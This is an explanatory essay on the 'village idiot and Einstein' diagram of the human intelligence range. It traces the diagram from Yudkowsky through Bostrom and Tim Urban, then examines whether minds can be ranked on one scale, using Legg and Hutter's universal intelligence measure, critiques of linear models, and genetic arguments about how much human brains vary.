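# The village idiot and Einstein comparison: how wide is the range of human intelligence?

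## What is the village idiot and Einstein comparison, and what does it claim?

The village idiot and Einstein comparison is a claim about how widely people differ in intelligence. It is usually drawn as a horizontal line on which the dullest and the most brilliant people stand almost side by side, with a chimpanzee and a mouse behind them and most of the line empty ahead. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence (AI) who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drew the line in his lectures and printed it in a 2008 essay, *My Childhood Role Model*. "Village idiot" is an old phrase for the dullest adult in a small community, and Albert Einstein represents the top of human ability.

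Writers on AI have used the drawing to argue that machines may go from dull to brilliant so quickly that people will have no time to react. They have also used it to make the more modest point that human genius need not be the upper limit of thought. Yudkowsky said in 2025 that he had underestimated the distance between the two figures, but how much that concedes depends on which of these claims the drawing is meant to support.

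### The lines in the essay

The essay has three diagrams. One shows intelligence as it looks in everyday life, on a line with only the village idiot at the left end and Einstein at the right. Yudkowsky thought people see it this way because they deal socially only with human minds. He called this view parochial and drew his own line, which has the mouse, the chimp, the village idiot and Einstein close together near the left and extends to the right with no more labels. The remaining diagram shows a scale that some academics seem to have in mind when they talk about transhumanism, the project of enhancing people with technology. It places mouse, chimp, village idiot, average human, college professor, transhuman and Einstein at even intervals. Yudkowsky credited the observation about these academics to the researcher Carl Shulman.

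None of the lines has units. Distance on Yudkowsky's own line mostly meant difference in brain design. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and he called any genetic differences between them "engine tweaks". He held that a chimpanzee's brain is much further from either man's than theirs are from each other. The list of shared parts is a weak argument. A reader of Overcoming Bias, the blog that carried the essay, pointed out that mice have all three parts too, so by the same test the distance from mouse to Einstein is tiny.

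Yudkowsky filled the empty right-hand side of the line with examples from science fiction: computers the size of Jupiter, galactic overminds, and the Douglas Adams machine that deduces the existence of rice pudding before anyone can switch it off. He admitted that reasoning from such examples is a fallacy. His better argument was that human brains are poorly suited to science. They evolved for hunting and for arguing over who gets the meat, and they struggle to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper. He compared Einstein doing physics with such a brain to somebody building the fastest car ever made out of Jello. This is a reason to doubt that Einstein sits at the end of the line, but it doesn't show how long the line is.

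### Hofstadter's disagreement

Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, saw the drawing at the 2006 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. He told Yudkowsky that it looked wrong and that Einstein "should be way off on the right." Yudkowsky, who had counted Hofstadter among his childhood heroes, was speechless. He attributed the disagreement to a cultural gap, since he had read about planet-sized brains in fiction at twelve.

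Yudkowsky gave no reason for Hofstadter's view, but several readers of the essay agreed with Hofstadter and offered reasons. One argued that the scale should measure what a mind can do, not its anatomy. Since Einstein could understand and solve many times more than the village idiot could, this reader thought the idiot probably belonged nearer to the chimp than to Einstein. Another reader, Anna Salamon, suggested that the scale could measure either how much design effort it takes to produce a mind or what the mind can accomplish, such as inventing technology. She thought the step from chimp to human was obviously far larger than any step between humans on the first measure, because evolution spent so much longer on it, but that the answer was much less clear on the second.

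Yudkowsky accepted Salamon's distinction between brain design and accomplishment. He agreed that his case was less obvious on the scale of accomplishment, but doubted that the two scales would differ as much as his critics supposed. He also objected to judging intelligence by achievements, since two identical Einsteins would have very different achievements if one were locked in an asylum. Even so, Salamon's distinction explains Hofstadter's remark at least as well as a lack of science fiction does. Someone thinking about accomplishment could look at a line drawn for brain design and reasonably say that Einstein was in the wrong place.

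### How the picture spread

The idea was already in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter that Yudkowsky drafted in August 2006 and Oxford University Press published in 2008 in the collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*. In it, Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that the whole range from village idiot to Einstein "fits into a small dot on the range from amoeba to human." He was criticizing the habit of hearing "intelligence" and thinking of a professor with a high IQ.

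IQ, short for intelligence quotient, is a ranking. Test makers score a person against other people of the same age and set the scale so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 15. About two thirds of people fall between 85 and 115, and about one in fifty scores above 130. The scale has no zero point, so a person with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as one with 70, and the scale does not extend to chimpanzees. People who do well on one mental test also tend to do well on others. Following Charles Spearman, psychologists call the common factor behind this tendency *g*, and it correlates with outcomes such as lifetime income.

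Yudkowsky objected that *g* describes differences between humans, while the ability that took people to the Moon is one all humans share and other species lack. He compared *g* to "millimeter height differences among a species of giants." IQ data cannot confirm or refute this claim, because IQ scores rank people against one another and do not measure how much intelligence they have in absolute terms.

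The chapter also introduced the space of possible minds, meaning all the ways a thinking system could be built. Yudkowsky asked readers to imagine a map of this space, with all humans in a tiny circle in one corner, all biological life in a slightly larger circle, and other kinds of minds everywhere else. He wrote that two AI designs might be less alike than a person and a petunia. A mind can be very unlike a human one without being any more capable, so a large map does not by itself imply a long line of intelligence levels.

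A 2011 web essay, *Plenty of Room Above Us*, used the comparison only to argue that humans are not near the top of the intelligence scale. It compared the gap between the village idiot and Einstein with the gap between the village idiot and a mouse, then listed ways a machine could outdo a brain. For example, nerve fibres carry signals at no more than about 75 metres per second, and the skull limits the brain's size.

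The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the comparison to a much wider audience with his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The title is his term for an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in practically every field of interest. Brundage (2015) reported in *Taking superintelligence seriously* that Bostrom followed Yudkowsky in suggesting that the difference between a village idiot and Einstein is probably smaller than the difference between Einstein and a superintelligence. The gap used as a yardstick had changed with each version. It ran from amoeba to human in 2006, from chimp to idiot in 2008, from mouse to idiot in 2011, and from Einstein to a superintelligence in Bostrom's book. These claims differ greatly in strength. Hardly anyone would dispute that people are close together compared with the distance to an amoeba. The chimpanzee version is the contested one, and the superintelligence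 version depends on a mind that nobody had built.

In a 2015 TED talk, Bostrom described the comparison as a sequence in time. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge published the passage. He said AI starts from nothing, reaches the level of a mouse after many years of hard work, then a chimpanzee after many more, then the village idiot after more still. "And, a few moments later, we are beyond Ed Witten," he said, naming a celebrated living physicist in Einstein's place. He compared AI progress to a train that does not stop at Humanville station. The book was more cautious about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Brundage noted that Bostrom took a fast or moderate takeoff seriously but wrote that a slow one could not be ruled out.

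Tim Urban, who writes and draws the popular blog Wait But Why, published a cartoon version the same year. In *The AI Revolution*, Urban (2015) showed AI passing the animals, then passing the dimmest human and Einstein at almost the same moment. He also introduced lay readers to three levels of AI, using terms that are still in use. Narrow AI does one kind of job. Urban's example, in remarks reported by Knowledge at Wharton, was the music service Pandora, which can recommend a song but can't give dating advice. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, has the breadth that narrow AI lacks. Definitions vary, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, quote a typical one from Google DeepMind, which defines AGI as at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is the highest level. Within months, the Future of Life Institute,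 a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, recommended Urban's series as a primer for the layperson (Guan, 2015). BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI, later listed it as a course reading.

### Three claims in one picture

By 2015, then, the drawing was carrying at least three claims.

- The room-above claim: minds far more capable than any human are possible.
- The narrow-band claim: the human range is small compared with the distance from other animals to humans.
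- The fast-crossing claim: AI will take little time to go from the bottom of the human range to the top.

The human range here is the span from the weakest ordinary human performance to the best ever, on some stated measure. The definition specifies "ordinary" because, as Grace (2015) observed in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, people can be impaired to any degree and some are dead. Including them would extend the range down to no ability at all, a level AI passed long ago without anyone taking it as a sign that AI would soon surpass living people.

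Suppose that a single scale of ability exists. Let *A* be the distance on it from a chimpanzee to the weakest ordinary human, *H* the human range, *R* the distance from the best human to the best possible mind, and *v* the average speed at which AI improves while it is inside the human range. The room-above claim is that *R* is large. The narrow-band claim is that *H*/*A* is small. The fast-crossing claim is that *H*/*v*, the number of years AI takes to cross the human range, is small. The definitions allow any one of these claims to be true while the other two are false.

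The blogger Scott Alexander gave numbers for one such world in Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017). He imagined a "Zoological IQ" on which a mouse scores 10, a chimp 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. The human range is then 150 points, five times the distance from chimp to idiot, so the narrow-band claim is false. Alexander also supposed that a project might need five years to reach the chimp's level. At that steady pace of four points a year, AI would take about 37 years to get from the idiot to Einstein, so the fast-crossing claim is false too. The scale could still run to 10,000, which would leave plenty of room above Einstein.

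If the chimp is instead at 20, the idiot at 170, Einstein at 180 and the ceiling at 185, the human band is very narrow, but there is almost no room above it. Progress might also slow near the ceiling, and at a quarter of a point a year, going from the idiot to Einstein would take 40 years. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning, has suggested a limit of roughly this kind. In remarks that Brundage quotes, he said that AI research might one day hit a wall of growing complexity, and that human intelligence might face the same wall.

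AI could cross the human range quickly even if that range is wide and the ceiling on intelligence is just above Einstein. If AI improved by 300 points a year once it had the right design, it would cross Alexander's wide human range in six months. Alexander himself raised the possibility of such a speed, comparing it to the hydrogen bomb, which was very hard to invent, but after that a bigger one mainly needed more hydrogen.

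The claims do bear on each other as evidence. If *v* stays the same, a smaller *H* means a shorter crossing, which is why the drawing feels like a forecast. Grace, who studies the history and future of AI progress, set out this reasoning in order to reject it. The argument is that human brains are nearly identical, so the human band must be narrow and AI will cross it quickly. Her counterexample was a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, some of which barely crawl because a part has broken. An afternoon's repair might make a slow one fast, but someone who is building a first car from nothing and has just got it to two miles per hour may still be two centuries of work away from a rocket car. The cars in the yard differ little in design, even though the builder would need an enormous amount of work to get from the slowest one's speed to the fastest one's. A narrow human band is a reason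 to expect a fast crossing only if *H* is small when measured by the work that remains.

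## What does the line measure, and can minds be ranked on one line?

The line could measure either design effort or accomplishment, a distinction Anna Salamon drew in a 2008 comment. She also thought that, on the scale of accomplishment, the step from chimp to human looks less dominant if you subtract one technological record from another than if you compare their logarithms. So anyone who draws the line has to choose both a quantity and a way to compare amounts of it. Yudkowsky's reply dealt almost entirely with the choice of quantity.

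### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky said he wanted the line to show what produces accomplishments, not the accomplishments themselves. His example of two identical Einsteins, one of them locked in an asylum, separates ability from opportunity, but it doesn't show that the line measures brain design. If both Einsteins were given a desk, a library and ten years, they would do about equally well, and the village idiot, given the same, would not do as well. What a mind could do under equal conditions is still a kind of accomplishment, and it seems to be what the essay's critics meant by the range of problems Einstein could solve.

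Yudkowsky also warned against choosing a scale to suit the answer. If the scale counts how many times a mind has invented general relativity, Einstein scores one and everyone else, including the chimp, scores zero. He asked whether any scale that seemed natural to a non-human, such as a chimpanzee or a General Systems Vehicle (a giant thinking spaceship in Iain M. Banks's novels), would put Einstein so far ahead.

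The warning is fair, but it applies equally to scales that push the two men together, such as a count of shared brain parts. The chimp in *My Childhood Role Model* can't tell Einstein from the village idiot, but a chimp couldn't tell a correct proof from a page of scribble either, so it isn't a neutral judge. A later reader of the essay showed how much the distances on the line depend on the weight given to each ability. If theoretical physics counts most, Einstein is far to the right and the average person is near the chimp and the mouse. If language counts most, the two people are close together and the chimp is well behind. If vision counts most, all three are at nearly the same point. This reader thought there were good arguments for each choice.

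Yudkowsky's other argument was a thought experiment in which a virus killed so many people with high IQs that the whole curve moved one standard deviation to the left. He said the next generation would still have physicists. They might be people who would have managed a McDonald's in our world, but their teachers would have thought them bright from an early age, and they would have grown up thinking so too. He also said that in a clever enough population, Einstein might have been the slow child in class and ended up as a janitor.

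This is a good argument that careers and self-image depend on rank, but we can learn little from it about distance. If IQ follows a bell curve exactly, about one person in 44 scores above 130 today. After the virus, about one in 740 would reach the level we now call 130. The share above today's 160 would fall from one in 32,000 to one in 3.5 million. Universities could still fill every physics post, but they would have far fewer people as able as those they now hire. The two sides disagree about whether physics would then go on at anything like its present pace, and the thought experiment assumes an answer. The shift is also only 15 points, much less than the distance from the village idiot to Einstein.

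### Ratios and differences

Even if the two sides agreed on a quantity to measure, they could disagree about how far apart to place the minds on the line, because gaps can be compared by division or by subtraction. Slate Star Codex gave an example using the encephalization quotient, which relates an animal's brain size to its body size and sometimes predicts how clever the animal is. Mice have a quotient of 0.5, chimps 2.5 and humans 7.5. By division, the mouse-chimp gap is larger, because a chimp has five times the quotient of a mouse and a human has three times that of a chimp. By subtraction, the chimp-human gap is larger, at 5 compared with 2.

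One reader suggested using logarithms to avoid the problem, but another replied that subtracting logarithms is equivalent to dividing the original numbers. The encephalization quotient is a rough guide to intelligence. Readers in the same discussion put it at about 4 for dolphins, well above the value for chimps, and at less than 2 for baleen whales.

The narrow-band claim can flip in the same way. The blog's invented Zoological IQ puts the chimp at 20, the village idiot at 50 and Einstein at 200. Suppose the idiot scored 100 instead. Subtraction gives a human range of 100 points and a distance of 80 from chimp to idiot, so the human range is wider. Division makes the human range much narrower, because Einstein has only twice the idiot's score, while the idiot has five times the chimp's. In general, someone who knows only the order of three points can stretch or squeeze the scale between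 them to give *H*/*A* any positive value.

Other sciences have this problem too, but they can settle it. A 60-decibel sound has a thousand times the power of a 30-decibel one, and engineers don't get confused because they know what they are measuring.

Readers of Yudkowsky's essay proposed comparing minds by their sentience quotient, a logarithmic measure of how efficiently a system processes information. Every human, including Einstein, scores around +13, and the limit for a superintelligence is around +50. These scores fit Yudkowsky's drawing, but they aren't strong support for it, because the scale measures efficiency rather than intelligence. As another reader objected, a Josephson junction, which is a superconducting electronic switch, scores around +23. That is ten billion times Einstein's efficiency.

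### A single number for any mind

A proper line would need a definition of intelligence that covers mice, people and machines. The computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007) published one in *Universal Intelligence*, a few months before Yudkowsky's essay. They collected definitions from psychologists and AI researchers, condensed them into the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned that idea into a formula.

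Legg and Hutter treat every test as a game played in rounds. In each round the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. The agent does not know the rules and has to work out what earns reward. In one example, somebody tosses two coins, and the agent keeps them if it correctly guesses the number of heads. With fair coins the best guess is always one. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a while and change its guess. Legg and Hutter thought almost any game, puzzle or problem would fit this form.

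The universal intelligence of an agent is a weighted sum of how well it does in all such games:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent. It can be anything that chooses actions on the basis of what has happened so far, including a person pressing buttons.
- μ (mu) is one environment, with its own rules for observations and rewards.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
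- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in that environment, a number from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment: the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some chosen computer, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of program length cuts the weight in half.
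- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score.

The environments have to be weighted because there are infinitely many of them, and a sum that gave them all the same positive weight would usually be infinite. Legg and Hutter gave more weight to simple environments because of Occam's razor, the rule that the simplest explanation that fits the data is the best one. They pointed out that IQ tests also reward choosing the simplest explanation. Asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, an intelligent person says 10, although a polynomial can produce the same four numbers and then 58.

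Legg and Hutter also used the weights to answer a critic, Edmonds, who had argued that the "no free lunch" theorem makes universal intelligence impossible. Roughly, the theorem is that every method does equally well when averaged evenly over all possible problems. They replied that they do not average evenly. This is correct but awkward, because if an even average would give every method the same score, then the ranking comes from the weights.

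For simple agents the formula gives a sensible order. An agent that acts at random scores lowest, apart from agents that try to fail. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, also scores very low, because it does well in one complicated environment and badly in nearly all the others. A crude learner that records which actions have earned rewards ranks above Deep Blue. A learner that remembers the last two rounds scores higher still, because it can discover, for example, that alternating between two actions earns more reward. A learner that also plans two steps ahead will climb a slide's ladder, which earns nothing, to get the reward for sliding down. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had defined earlier and that no computer could run. It weighs every environment it might be in and always picks the action with the highest expected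 future reward.

People are harder to place. Legg and Hutter noted that much of the human brain is specialized for handling the human senses, and they wondered whether people would score well compared with some learning algorithms. They couldn't check, because no program can compute K exactly. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, tried to turn the definition into a practical test. The 2007 paper showed what a single line could mean, but it gave no score for a chimp, a village idiot or Einstein.

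### How the weights decide the ranking

A small made-up example shows how much the ranking can depend on the reference machine. Suppose there are only two environments, a maze and a market. On one machine, the shortest program for the maze is 3 bits long and the shortest for the market is 10, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/1,024. Agent P earns 0.5 in the maze and nothing in the market, while agent Q earns 0.2 in the maze and 0.9 in the market. P scores about 0.063 and Q about 0.026, so P ranks as more intelligent. On another machine, the market takes 3 bits and the maze takes 10. With the same behaviour, P now scores about 0.0005 and Q about 0.113, so Q ranks as more intelligent, with a score more than 200 times P's.

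Legg and Hutter knew about this problem. Changing the machine can change a program's length by no more than a fixed number of bits, because one machine can always run a program that imitates the other. They hoped that if everyone used simple reference machines, the choice would make little difference to highly intelligent agents. But changing a program's length by a fixed number of bits changes its weight by a fixed factor, and in the made-up case seven bits were enough to reverse the order.

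Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* how much scores depend on the choice of reference machine, and called the measure "entirely subjective". They took any rule of behaviour that a computer could follow, even "do nothing", and described an environment that behaves normally while the agent obeys the rule but gives no reward ever again after the first disobedience. On a suitable reference machine, this environment gets nearly all the weight, so an agent that does nothing can score close to the maximum. On a different machine, AIXI itself scores close to zero.

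They also proved a result that does not depend on weights. No agent can do at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in at least one, because for any difference between the two, there is an environment where that difference lowers the first agent's score. Legg and Hutter had described such a case in 2007. A man lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks about each in turn, "Yes or no?" Saying yes wins the note. After a dozen rounds any intelligent person will be saying yes every time, but the man has secretly decided to shoot anyone who says yes in round 13. A less intelligent person who hasn't spotted the pattern might say no in that round and survive.

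Nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural reference machine, so environments like these can't simply be dismissed as perverse. Leike and Hutter agreed that the machines in their proofs were unnatural. In 2010, Markus Müller looked for machines that other machines can imitate with short programs, but the mathematical problem turned out to have no solution. You can also require the machine to have a short translation into some standard machine, but then somebody has to choose the standard. The proofs leave open whether some weightings are more reasonable than others, but they show that a weighting can't be chosen by mathematics alone, so someone has to decide which environments matter, a judgment the formula was supposed to make unnecessary.

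*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts Legg and Hutter's idea of judging performance across a wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights. In *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), Samuel Alexander (not the blogger Scott Alexander) objected that the weights favour simple environments too heavily. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost completely on those at or below 100. If Einstein's advantage over the village idiot shows up mainly in environments that take a long program to describe, it will barely affect his score, and the human range will look narrow because of the weights. The chimp's distance from the idiot may shrink for the same reason, so the effect on *H*/*A* is unclear.

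Samuel Alexander proposed comparing agents by election instead of by score. The environments are the voters, and each votes for whichever of two agents earns more reward in it. With a finite number of voters, this runs into Arrow's impossibility theorem. Under that theorem, any voting system that meets two modest conditions makes one voter a dictator. The conditions are that a unanimous vote wins and that the group's ranking of two options depends only on how the voters rank those two. Here the dictator would be a single environment that decides which agents are more intelligent. Alexander proved that no single environment can decide this, because an agent that ignored everything and played the right moves from memory would score as well as one that understood the game.

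With infinitely many environments, some election rules have no dictator, and each of these rules ranks all agents. But different rules give different rankings, and although logicians have proved that such rules exist, nobody can write one out in full. Alexander also found that the ranking can depend on attitudes to risk. If environments can take reward away, these attitudes affect whether it counts as more intelligent to stop after a small safe gain or to keep playing for more. He thought risk was probably only one of many such hidden choices.

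### The argument against linear models

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel reach a similar conclusion without the mathematics. They argue against what they call the linear model, on which every intelligent being has at least a rough place on one scale from less to more intelligent. "Linear" here describes the ranking, not the speed of progress. Someone who predicts that machine intelligence will grow exponentially also needs the linear model, because that growth has to be measured on a single scale.

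Critics of the scale first question the "human level" it uses as a landmark. This level shifts, because people stopped treating chess as the peak of intellect once machines had mastered it. It is also vague, because locating it would require listing all the kinds of task, deciding how much each should count, measuring performance on each and combining the results. One model might then give a system 3.56 points of intelligence, but there would always be an equally plausible model that gave a very different score. The choice of humans as the landmark is also hard to justify, since apes presumably have general intelligence too and could be used instead.

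A deeper problem, in their view, is that there may be no single thing for the scale to measure. Picking out objects in a cluttered scene, grasping a cup and responding to somebody's mood all take very complex processing, but it is not obvious that any of them belongs on the same scale as solving verbal puzzles. A scale without vision leaves out a large part of what brains do, but if vision is included, somebody has to decide how many points it is worth.

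Chilson and Schwitzgebel then define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter did, as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are an enormous number of possible goals and environments, and people do well in only a small share of them. Humans can't detect electric fields in water or communicate with dolphins by echolocation, and most of our plans would fail quickly in the deep sea. There is no neutral way to list goals and environments or to decide how much each should count. When performance in one area poorly predicts performance in another, a single number leaves out most of the information. They conclude that intelligence has a huge number of dimensions and that any single scale is arbitrary.

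Their paper builds on the work of another philosopher, Schneider, whose *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (2024) contrasts AGI with what she calls savant systems, which are far better than people at some things and far worse at others. She counts present-day chatbots among them. Chilson and Schwitzgebel report her view that such a system would have to become worse at many things to match a normal human, and that people who wait for a human-like machine as a warning of superintelligence may therefore wait too long.

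Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept the warning but refine the reasoning. If there were a single scale, a machine that rose from below us to above us would have to pass through our overall level, though its mix of strengths and weaknesses could be very unlike ours. They call ability with such a mix "strange intelligence". But they deny that intelligence has a well-defined top or a well-defined human level. They don't think one absurd mistake, such as an image classifier taking a strawberry for a toy poodle, proves that a machine is stupid, since people fall for optical illusions.

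The dispute affects forecasts as well as definitions. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds three meanings of "intelligence" in Bostrom's book: the ability to do most of the mental tasks that people do, a single measurable quantity, and skill at prediction and planning. According to the essay, the argument for runaway self-improvement depends on the second meaning. If a machine has intelligence *I* and improves itself at a rate proportional to *I*, then d*I*/d*t* = *cI*, and *I* grows exponentially. If intelligence is a set of separate skills, no single quantity can serve as *I* in this equation.

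A reader replied that the single quantity was a distraction, since a machine could improve several skills at once. I think the reader is right, but concedes something in saying so.

Skills that help build AI, such as programming, could reinforce one another and grow exponentially, while skills that don't might lag behind. The result would be an explosion in some abilities rather than in a general quantity called intelligence.

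### How much of the line survives

The case against ranking people on a single scale is fairly weak. Chilson and Schwitzgebel rely on the psychologist Howard Gardner, who holds that human abilities are largely separate. But the existence of *g* is evidence against his view, and Legg and Hutter say it is widely recognized that the standard tests all measure approximately the same thing. They add that the scores are stable over a person's life and predict things like academic success. Whatever *g* turns out to be, it is real enough to justify ranking Einstein above the village idiot.

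It doesn't apply much beyond that, because it describes differences within one species. Legg and Hutter thought that a program made up of separate tricks for number series, shape puzzles and verbal analogies might get a respectable IQ while being next to useless for anything else. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make the same point about language models that score above the human average on IQ tests.

A better reason to expect some order across different kinds of mind is that many tasks share subtasks. Remembering what just happened, spotting a pattern and planning a few steps ahead are useful in almost any task. Legg and Hutter's simple learners illustrate this. The one that remembers two rounds can exploit every regularity that the simpler one can, and others too, so it ranks higher under any ordinary choice of weights. The reader who answered the 2018 critique similarly suggested that a few features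 of the human mind might account for nearly all of our reasoning ability. That is a guess, but if it is even partly true, there are far fewer independent dimensions than tasks.

A rough ordering of minds can stay the same even when people disagree a lot about how much weight to give each ability. Suppose a person scores 0.9 on everything except echolocation, where they score 0, and a bat scores 0.1 on everything except echolocation, where it scores 1. The bat ranks higher only if echolocation makes up more than 44% of the total. Someone could give it that much weight, but they would need a good reason. The order of human, chimp and mouse is probably robust in the same way.

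The distances are much less robust than the order. In the invented example below, the chimp, the village idiot and Einstein score 10, 90 and 95 on everyday tasks, and 0, 0 and 100 on theoretical physics. The rows differ only in the weight given to physics.

| Weight on physics | Chimp | Village idiot | Einstein | Chimp to idiot (*A*) | Idiot to Einstein (*H*) | *H*/*A* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
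| 10% | 9 | 81 | 95.5 | 72 | 14.5 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 5 | 45 | 97.5 | 40 | 52.5 | 1.3 |
| 90% | 1 | 9 | 99.5 | 8 | 90.5 | 11.3 |

The order is the same in every row, but the human range varies from a fifth of the distance between chimp and idiot to eleven times that distance. Yudkowsky's drawing matches the top row, and Hofstadter's remark fits the other two. Both men could have agreed on every score in the example and still drawn different lines.

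Without a single line for ranking minds, the narrow-band claim is weakened most, because it compares two distances and so needs a common scale and a unit. Without those, it is neither true nor false. It can still make sense on a stated measure. For example, "Evolution needed far less work to produce the differences between people than to produce the difference between people and chimps" is a definite claim, and so is a claim about scores on a particular test. But evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other.

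The claim that AI crosses the human range quickly holds up better, as long as it is about one task at a time. For chess, the crossing time runs from the year a program first played as well as a human beginner to the year one first beat every human. Stretching the scale between those two levels changes neither date. But there is no single moment at which AI as a whole enters or leaves the human range. Each task has its own crossing, and current AI systems, whose abilities are uneven, are at very different stages of them.

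The claim that there is room above human intelligence hardly depends on the line. If a machine beats the best human at every task on a list, it ranks higher however the tasks are weighted. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that such a machine is likely, because they expect people to keep some advantages for as long as our brains work differently from computers. That difference is a reason to expect machines to have an odd mix of strengths, but it doesn't show that they must stay below the human level at any particular task. A pocket calculator, for example, works nothing like a brain, yet people can't beat it at any kind of long multiplication.

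## Does the similarity of human brains show that the human range is narrow?

The narrow-band claim needs a stated measure, and the one that suits it best is brain design. The argument runs in three steps.

1. All people have the same brain parts, connected in the same general way.
2. The differences between a dull person and a brilliant one must therefore be small adjustments to a shared design.
3. So little design effort separates dull from brilliant.

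Someone who accepts the third step will expect AI engineers to get from one level to the other quickly. Good evidence supports the first two steps, but the third doesn't follow for anyone building a mind from scratch.

A list of shared parts can't establish even the first step, since mice have a cerebellum too. Yudkowsky had a better reason for that step, based on the genetics of sexual reproduction.

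### Why people share one design

Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*, tried to explain how people can have a single human nature when almost no two of them have the same genes. They compared organs to a car engine. An engine will run with a radiator hose of a different colour, and slightly better or worse if one part changes a little. But completely redesigning one part stops the engine, unless the parts around it change to match. An organ's parts must also fit together, and building one takes hundreds or thousands of genes. Sexual reproduction reshuffles those genes in every generation, because each parent passes on a random half.

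Suppose that some people had a mental mechanism that others lacked, and that it required ten genes, each carried by half the population. Only one person in 1,024 (1/2 multiplied by itself ten times) would have all ten. If a child took each gene at random from one parent or the other, a parent with all ten genes and an average partner would produce a child with all ten only about one time in 18. Natural selection would favor each gene only weakly, since it would be useful only to people who also had the other nine.

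Most people have a mechanism that needs ten genes only if each gene is nearly universal. If 99% of people carry each gene, about 90% have all ten. If the mechanism needs a thousand genes, then even when 99.9% of people carry each one, only about 37% have them all.

Yudkowsky based his comparison on the similarity of human brains in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008). He argued that Einstein could not have had mental machinery that other humans lacked. At most, Einstein was lucky enough to have a dozen of the small genetic improvements that circulate in the population, and each of his children would have inherited about half of them. Yudkowsky made an exception for a village idiot with a "knockout", a single mutation that disables a whole mechanism.

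One reader objected that a gene can spread before the genes it depends on are universal. If gene B needs gene A, and only a fifth of the population has A, selection still favors B, but five times more weakly, provided that B does no harm on its own. This is a fair correction to the account of how complex machinery begins to evolve, but it does much less to show that a mechanism with hundreds of parts could stay confined to a few people.

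Tooby and Cosmides allowed for some exceptions. Men and women differ in coordinated ways, but everybody has nearly all the genes for building both sexes, and a single gene switches between them. A trait that depends on one gene, such as the ability to digest milk as an adult, can also vary freely. The most important exception is variation in amount. No two stomachs have exactly the same size or shape, and verbal skill, memory and talent vary from person to person in a similar way. Tooby and Cosmides suggested imagining that everyone began with an identical brain and then received 10,000 microscopic lesions in random places, plus a few larger ones.

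The genetic argument therefore rules out a genius with an extra mental organ, but it doesn't limit how much the small adjustments can affect performance. Runners have nearly identical bodies, yet the fastest of them run a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones, according to AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence*.

### Broken fuel tanks

Grace accepted that human brains are very similar but disputed the inference that the range of human intelligence is therefore narrow. The smartest people may have better copies of the same brain design.

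Her example of a yard of rocket cars illustrates the difference. An afternoon's repair can make a slow car with a broken fuel tank fast, because it already contains nearly all the design effort that goes into a fast car. A home-made car that has just reached two miles per hour is as slow as the broken one but contains almost none of that effort. The similarity of the cars in the yard doesn't show its builder how much work remains.

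Grace's more extreme example is a dead brain, which can closely resemble a living one. If little work separated the performance levels of similar brains, a machine that could do as much as a dead person would be close to matching a living person.

Her argument defeats the third step, which treats two kinds of effort as the same. Getting from dull to brilliant may take little effort for someone who already has the whole design and only needs to repair or adjust it, but any amount of effort for someone who lacks the design. The inference would hold for an AI that had almost everything a brilliant mind needs and performed badly because of a fault, but the similarity of human brains can't show whether any AI is like that.

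Grace does not dispute the other two steps, and her example relies on them, since its cars must share a design. Her argument also allows that the human range is narrow when measured by the work evolution had to do. Evolution built the shared design over a very long time, and the differences between people are small changes to it. She also did not argue that AI must cross the human range slowly.

### The balance between mutation and selection

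Another of Grace's reasons for not reading much into human variation is that we should expect it however hard intelligence is to design. Every generation adds new harmful mutations, and selection removes old ones. The mutational load, the stock of slightly harmful variants each person carries, settles at the level where these two processes balance.

Suppose each child is born with an average of *U* new harmful variants, and selection removes a fraction *s* of the existing variants in each generation. The average number per person, *N*, stops growing when *s* × *N* = *U*, so *N* = *U*/*s*. With one new variant per child and 1% removed per generation, the average person carries 100. Chance would spread people around that average with a standard deviation of about 10, so a few would carry 80 or fewer and a few 120 or more. If each variant slightly impairs the brain, people with 80 or fewer will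 tend to be cleverer than people with 120 or more.

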